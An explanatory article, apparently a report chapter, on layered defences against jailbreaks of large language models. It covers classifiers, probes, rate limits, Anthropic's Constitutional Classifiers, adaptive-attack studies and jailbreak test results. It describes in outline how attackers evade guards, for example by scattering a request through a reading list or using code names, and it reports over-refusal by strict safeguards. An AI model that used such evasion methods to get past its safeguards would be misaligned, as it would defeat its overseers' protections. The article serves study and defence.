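A persistent attacker eventually gets past SmoothLLM, or almost any other defence used on its own. Companies that run the leading models therefore layer their defences, so that each message and its answer have to pass several checks.

Suppose any one of n checks can block a message. Let mᵢ be the share of attacks that check i misses and fᵢ the share of harmless messages it wrongly blocks. If the checks make their mistakes independently,

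share of attacks missed = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

share of harmless messages blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly block 1% of harmless messages would together miss 0.1% of attacks but block about 3% of harmless messages, if their mistakes were independent. In practice, the gain in security is usually smaller because the checks tend to miss the same attacks. For example, a harmful question that looks like literary discussion may get past the bookshop's input guard, chatbot and output guard.

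### Checking the account

A bookshop could limit each customer to 50 messages an hour and suspend anyone whose messages its guard keeps blocking. These measures slow down best-of-N, PAIR and other attacks that need many attempts, make them easier to notice, and take almost no computing power. They don't stop a jailbreak that works the first time, such as one copied from a forum, and an attacker can get around them by opening more accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also points out that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models.

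Developers can also make a model stricter for some users. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated as having critical cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with more defenders to follow. Security researchers outside that group have to wait, even if they have good reasons to use it.

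### Screening the question

A guard classifier can screen a question before it reaches the chatbot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this helps, using a sample of prompts that human testers wrote to get past Anthropic's safeguards. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and safety training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers are probably so low because the testers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers.

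An input classifier can miss a request whose pieces are scattered through harmless text. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, describes these as reconstruction attacks. For example, the bookshop customer might hide the words of their question in a long reading list and ask the chatbot to put them together and answer. The message may look like an ordinary reading list to the input classifier. Such attacks often become easier to detect once the chatbot starts to reassemble the question in its answer.

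The UK government's AI Security Institute warned in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or encoding that its guard can't. But a guard as capable as the chatbot can cost nearly as much to run.

### Safety training and reasoning

If the question passes the input guard, the next defence is the chatbot's own safety training. Training is expensive, and developers must repeat it for each model, but Xu and colleagues note that it adds very little to the cost of each answer. It works best on attacks that resemble the training examples, such as the fixed role-play prompts and Base64 messages that now mostly fail on some models. Persuasion and gradual steering are harder to train against because the same words may come from a customer with a good reason to ask.

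OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap may arise because attacker models wrote the fixed test prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). However, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra's high refusal rates on these tests don't come only from recognising familiar attacks.

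Reasoning gives the model a chance to work out what a disguised request means before it answers. This may be why ciphers hardly ever worked on o1-mini, and why multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded about half as often with reasoning on as with it off. Reasoning also uses extra tokens, which makes every answer slower and more expensive, including answers to harmless questions.

A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on most jailbreak tests. Artificial Analysis avoids this in its December 2026 index by also counting the harmless requests that a model answers, though it gives more weight to refusing harmful ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did better than its predecessors at both. The Artificial Analysis index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and wrongful refusals are probably more common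 on those.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer can also monitor the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. The simplest monitor is a linear probe. If ψₜ is the list of numbers that describes the model's activity at token t, the probe calculates

score at token t = w · ψₜ + b

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A high score means that the exchange looks harmful. Anthropic's researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't make the probe flag a whole answer.

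A probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already produced ψₜ. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks, Anthropic's best probe held the attack success rate to about 1.4%, almost as low as the rate for a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

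A probe may catch a disguised request that a text classifier misses, because it examines the model's internal activity as the model processes the request. But the probe-like classifiers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on single exchanges became less likely to recognise harmful text the longer a Crescendo conversation went on. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the company's text classifiers did. A bookshop that rents its chatbot from another company can't add a probe, because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

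### Screening the answer

A guard that checks the chatbot's answer can block the murderer's name however the customer tricked the chatbot into giving it. Sharma and colleagues built an output classifier that scores the answer after every token and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. Customers can therefore read the answer as the chatbot writes it, instead of waiting for a check at the end.

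The software around the classifier has to work too. In Anthropic's test, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Output classifiers can miss answers that make sense only alongside the question. Suppose the customer tells the chatbot to call each character by the name of a cake ingredient. If the chatbot answers "The flour did it", a classifier that reads only the answer could not identify the character. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. It used about 50% more computing power than the separate input and output classifiers it replaced.

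Disguises can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but 49% under one attack that split up the request and disguised the answer, and 32.3% under another. Guessing would score about 25%. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Reviewing conversations and responding to incidents

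Reviewing a whole conversation can catch a Crescendo attack or a customer who rules out one suspect at a time. OpenAI also combines safety signals from several conversations and monitors more context for users it considers high-risk. This can catch someone who asks about the gardener on Monday and the doctor on Tuesday, unless they use different accounts or different companies' chatbots. These defences require the developer to process more text for each check and keep records of earlier requests.

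A wrong decision at this stage can interrupt hours of legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks for misuse and unauthorised actions might slow, pause or stop legitimate activity on Astra, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It expected the checks to disrupt legitimate work more at launch than it intended in the long run.

Developers also look for misuse after a model has answered. They can't take back the answer, but they can ban the account, block the technique and test future models against it. OpenAI has a team available around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks, and checks that old ones still fail on each new model.

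Blocking one technique often leaves similar ones working. According to the security vendor Penligent's description of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing. OpenAI blocked those reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A hurried fix can also cause more refusals of harmless requests, as Anthropic's did when its new classifier for Fable 5 flagged routine coding more often.

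None of these defences works well for a model that anyone can download. Its users can turn off the guards and cheaply undo the safety training, and the developer can't update copies it doesn't control.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry but blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example questions and answers for each category. Software then translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples.

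Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The best reports mostly exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

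The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only, with a longer list of allowed content. These raised refusals on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. Against new, automatically generated jailbreaks, they cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, but nobody had attacked the smaller classifiers by hand for that long.

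*Constitutional Classifiers++* tested four practical systems against human attackers. An attack counted as a high-risk jailbreak if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table shows how much compute each system uses relative to the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary queries blocked | Relative cost |
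|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The two systems that use the least compute send an exchange to a more compute-intensive check only if a lighter one flags it. If both checks must flag an exchange before it is blocked, the formulas for layered defence are reversed, so the rates of wrongful blocks are multiplied together and the miss rates are added. Anthropic therefore set the lighter classifier to flag nearly every known attack, even though this sent about 10% of all traffic to the larger classifier.

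This arrangement also explains most of the savings in compute. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, so running it on all traffic and the larger one on 10% takes 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. A probe uses almost no compute and sends only 5.5% of traffic onwards, which brings the total down to about 5.5%, roughly an eighth of 43%. For the exchanges the probe sends on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

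The evidence that the newest system is also the most secure is weaker, because the attackers found so few jailbreaks. If the newest system had the oldest system's rate, attackers would be expected to find 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate of the system with two classifiers, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. The four systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

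Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. They found four jailbreaks that answered all eight on the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak on the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Universal jailbreaks may therefore exist even when a paid test finds none.

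Refusals fell less than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the newest system's 0.050% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 figure counted conversations instead of queries and came from a different set of classifiers. When Anthropic rebuilt the older design, the rebuilt version blocked only 0.073% of queries.

Even when a system blocks only 0.050% of queries, most of the blocked queries can be harmless. Out of a million queries, the system would block 500. If only ten of the million were real attempts to get help with such weapons, at least 490 of the blocked queries would come from people with no such aim.

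### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many papers that propose a defence report near-zero success rates for attacks that predate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a contest with more than 500 people. They checked the successful attacks by hand. The table covers nine of the twelve defences.

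| Defence | Method | Built to stop | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Protective text added to the prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marking which text to trust | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeating the user's request | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
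| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Prompt injection | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the training defences to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of adversarial examples also failed and only training against newly generated attacks held up.

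Only two of the twelve defences were built against jailbreaks, so the paper's results apply more to prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. When they attacked the detectors, the automated search received each detector's confidence score. A company can hide that score from its users and suspend accounts that trigger the detector repeatedly.

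Although the human attackers had much less information, they got past every defence they faced. On one selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. Hundreds of people were working separately, and a single person would have done worse, but a company with millions of users also has to expect many attackers.

Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary business notes, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also block genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a useful but limited layer of defence, because detectors are easy to add and stop less determined attackers.

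### How deployed models are doing

The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 leading models, and by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one unnamed model and over 7 hours to get it from another released six months later. An attack that was already public worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new technique. The times come from one successful search on each model, so the fortyfold difference is only a rough measure of progress.

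The improvement is also concentrated in a few subjects. The institute's testers took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*). Across recent models from different companies, the time for similar requests ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards. In a contest the institute ran with the testing company Gray Swan, the models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

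Cyber misuse seems harder to block than biological misuse, perhaps because cyber attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. The institute's experts found a jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 give prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Gray Swan's tracker has more recent figures for three models tested in November 2026. The table shows the chance that a single attempt gets past each model's safeguards.

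| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models did slightly worse on biology. In a public contest that Gray Swan held the same month, attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and on 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates are averages over many people, and a skilled attacker may do much better. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model.

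### Why testers' figures can't be compared

The 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and the rate of high-risk jailbreaks in Anthropic's newest test measure different things, so the roughly 2,800-fold gap between them doesn't show how much safer Claude is. Gray Swan counts single successful attempts, whereas Anthropic counted techniques that got answers to at least six different questions.

| Tester | What it tested | Who or what attacked | Result |
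|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's own refusals | Attacker models | 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests refused |
| Gray Swan | GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse | A private set of single-turn and multi-turn attacks | 1.4% of attempts succeeded |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a probe and classifier | People paid for successful jailbreaks | 1 high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two unnamed systems on biological misuse | Its own experts | A universal jailbreak after 10 minutes and after over 7 hours |

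The tests covered different layers of defence. OpenAI's system card reports tests of Astra without the classifiers that protect the public version, so its jailbreak results give little indication of how often a user would succeed. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their companies' own services, which can include such classifiers, but runs downloadable models without any. A gap between the two groups in its index may therefore come partly from the classifiers.

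The attackers' knowledge also matters. OpenAI gave the UK institute models with some protections removed, prototypes of its safeguards, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also turned off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately. An outsider would probably have needed longer to find the same jailbreaks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how hard the questions are.

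"Attempt" means different things in different tests. In Gray Swan's public contest, every message counts as an attempt, while its tests of chemical and biological misuse also include attacks that take several messages. For its multi-turn tests, OpenAI reports how often Astra withstands every one of a given number of attacks, a measure that gets stricter as the number grows. A fair comparison would use the same attackers, requests, safeguards, number of attempts and judge. Gray Swan's figures for different models in one test come closest to this, so they are more useful for ranking those models than for predicting how often real attackers will succeed.

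### Are jailbreaks costly or still unsolved?

Layered defences have made the best-protected models take a lot of work to jailbreak on a few dangerous subjects. The UK institute's experts could once succeed by copying a public attack, but later needed most of a day. Anthropic's paid testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours of combined work on the company's newest system. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking each model vary widely between companies. Someone without expert skills would probably need longer than the experts did, and might lose their account while trying.

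But any organised group can manage seven hours of expert work, and only one person has to find a universal jailbreak. They can share it with people who could never have found it themselves, and it will keep working until the developer notices. The evidence of progress is much weaker for most other kinds of harm, as the 10-minute jailbreaks show.

Finding jailbreaks could also become easier if attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Developers can use automated attacks too, as OpenAI does to find weaknesses before release. Davies expects both sides to keep improving and thinks developers are still "a long way from cracking it" against determined attackers.

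A defence that only delays misuse can still be valuable, because it gives software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it cheaply. The buffer ends when a model with weaker safeguards gains the same ability. In late 2025, the institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.
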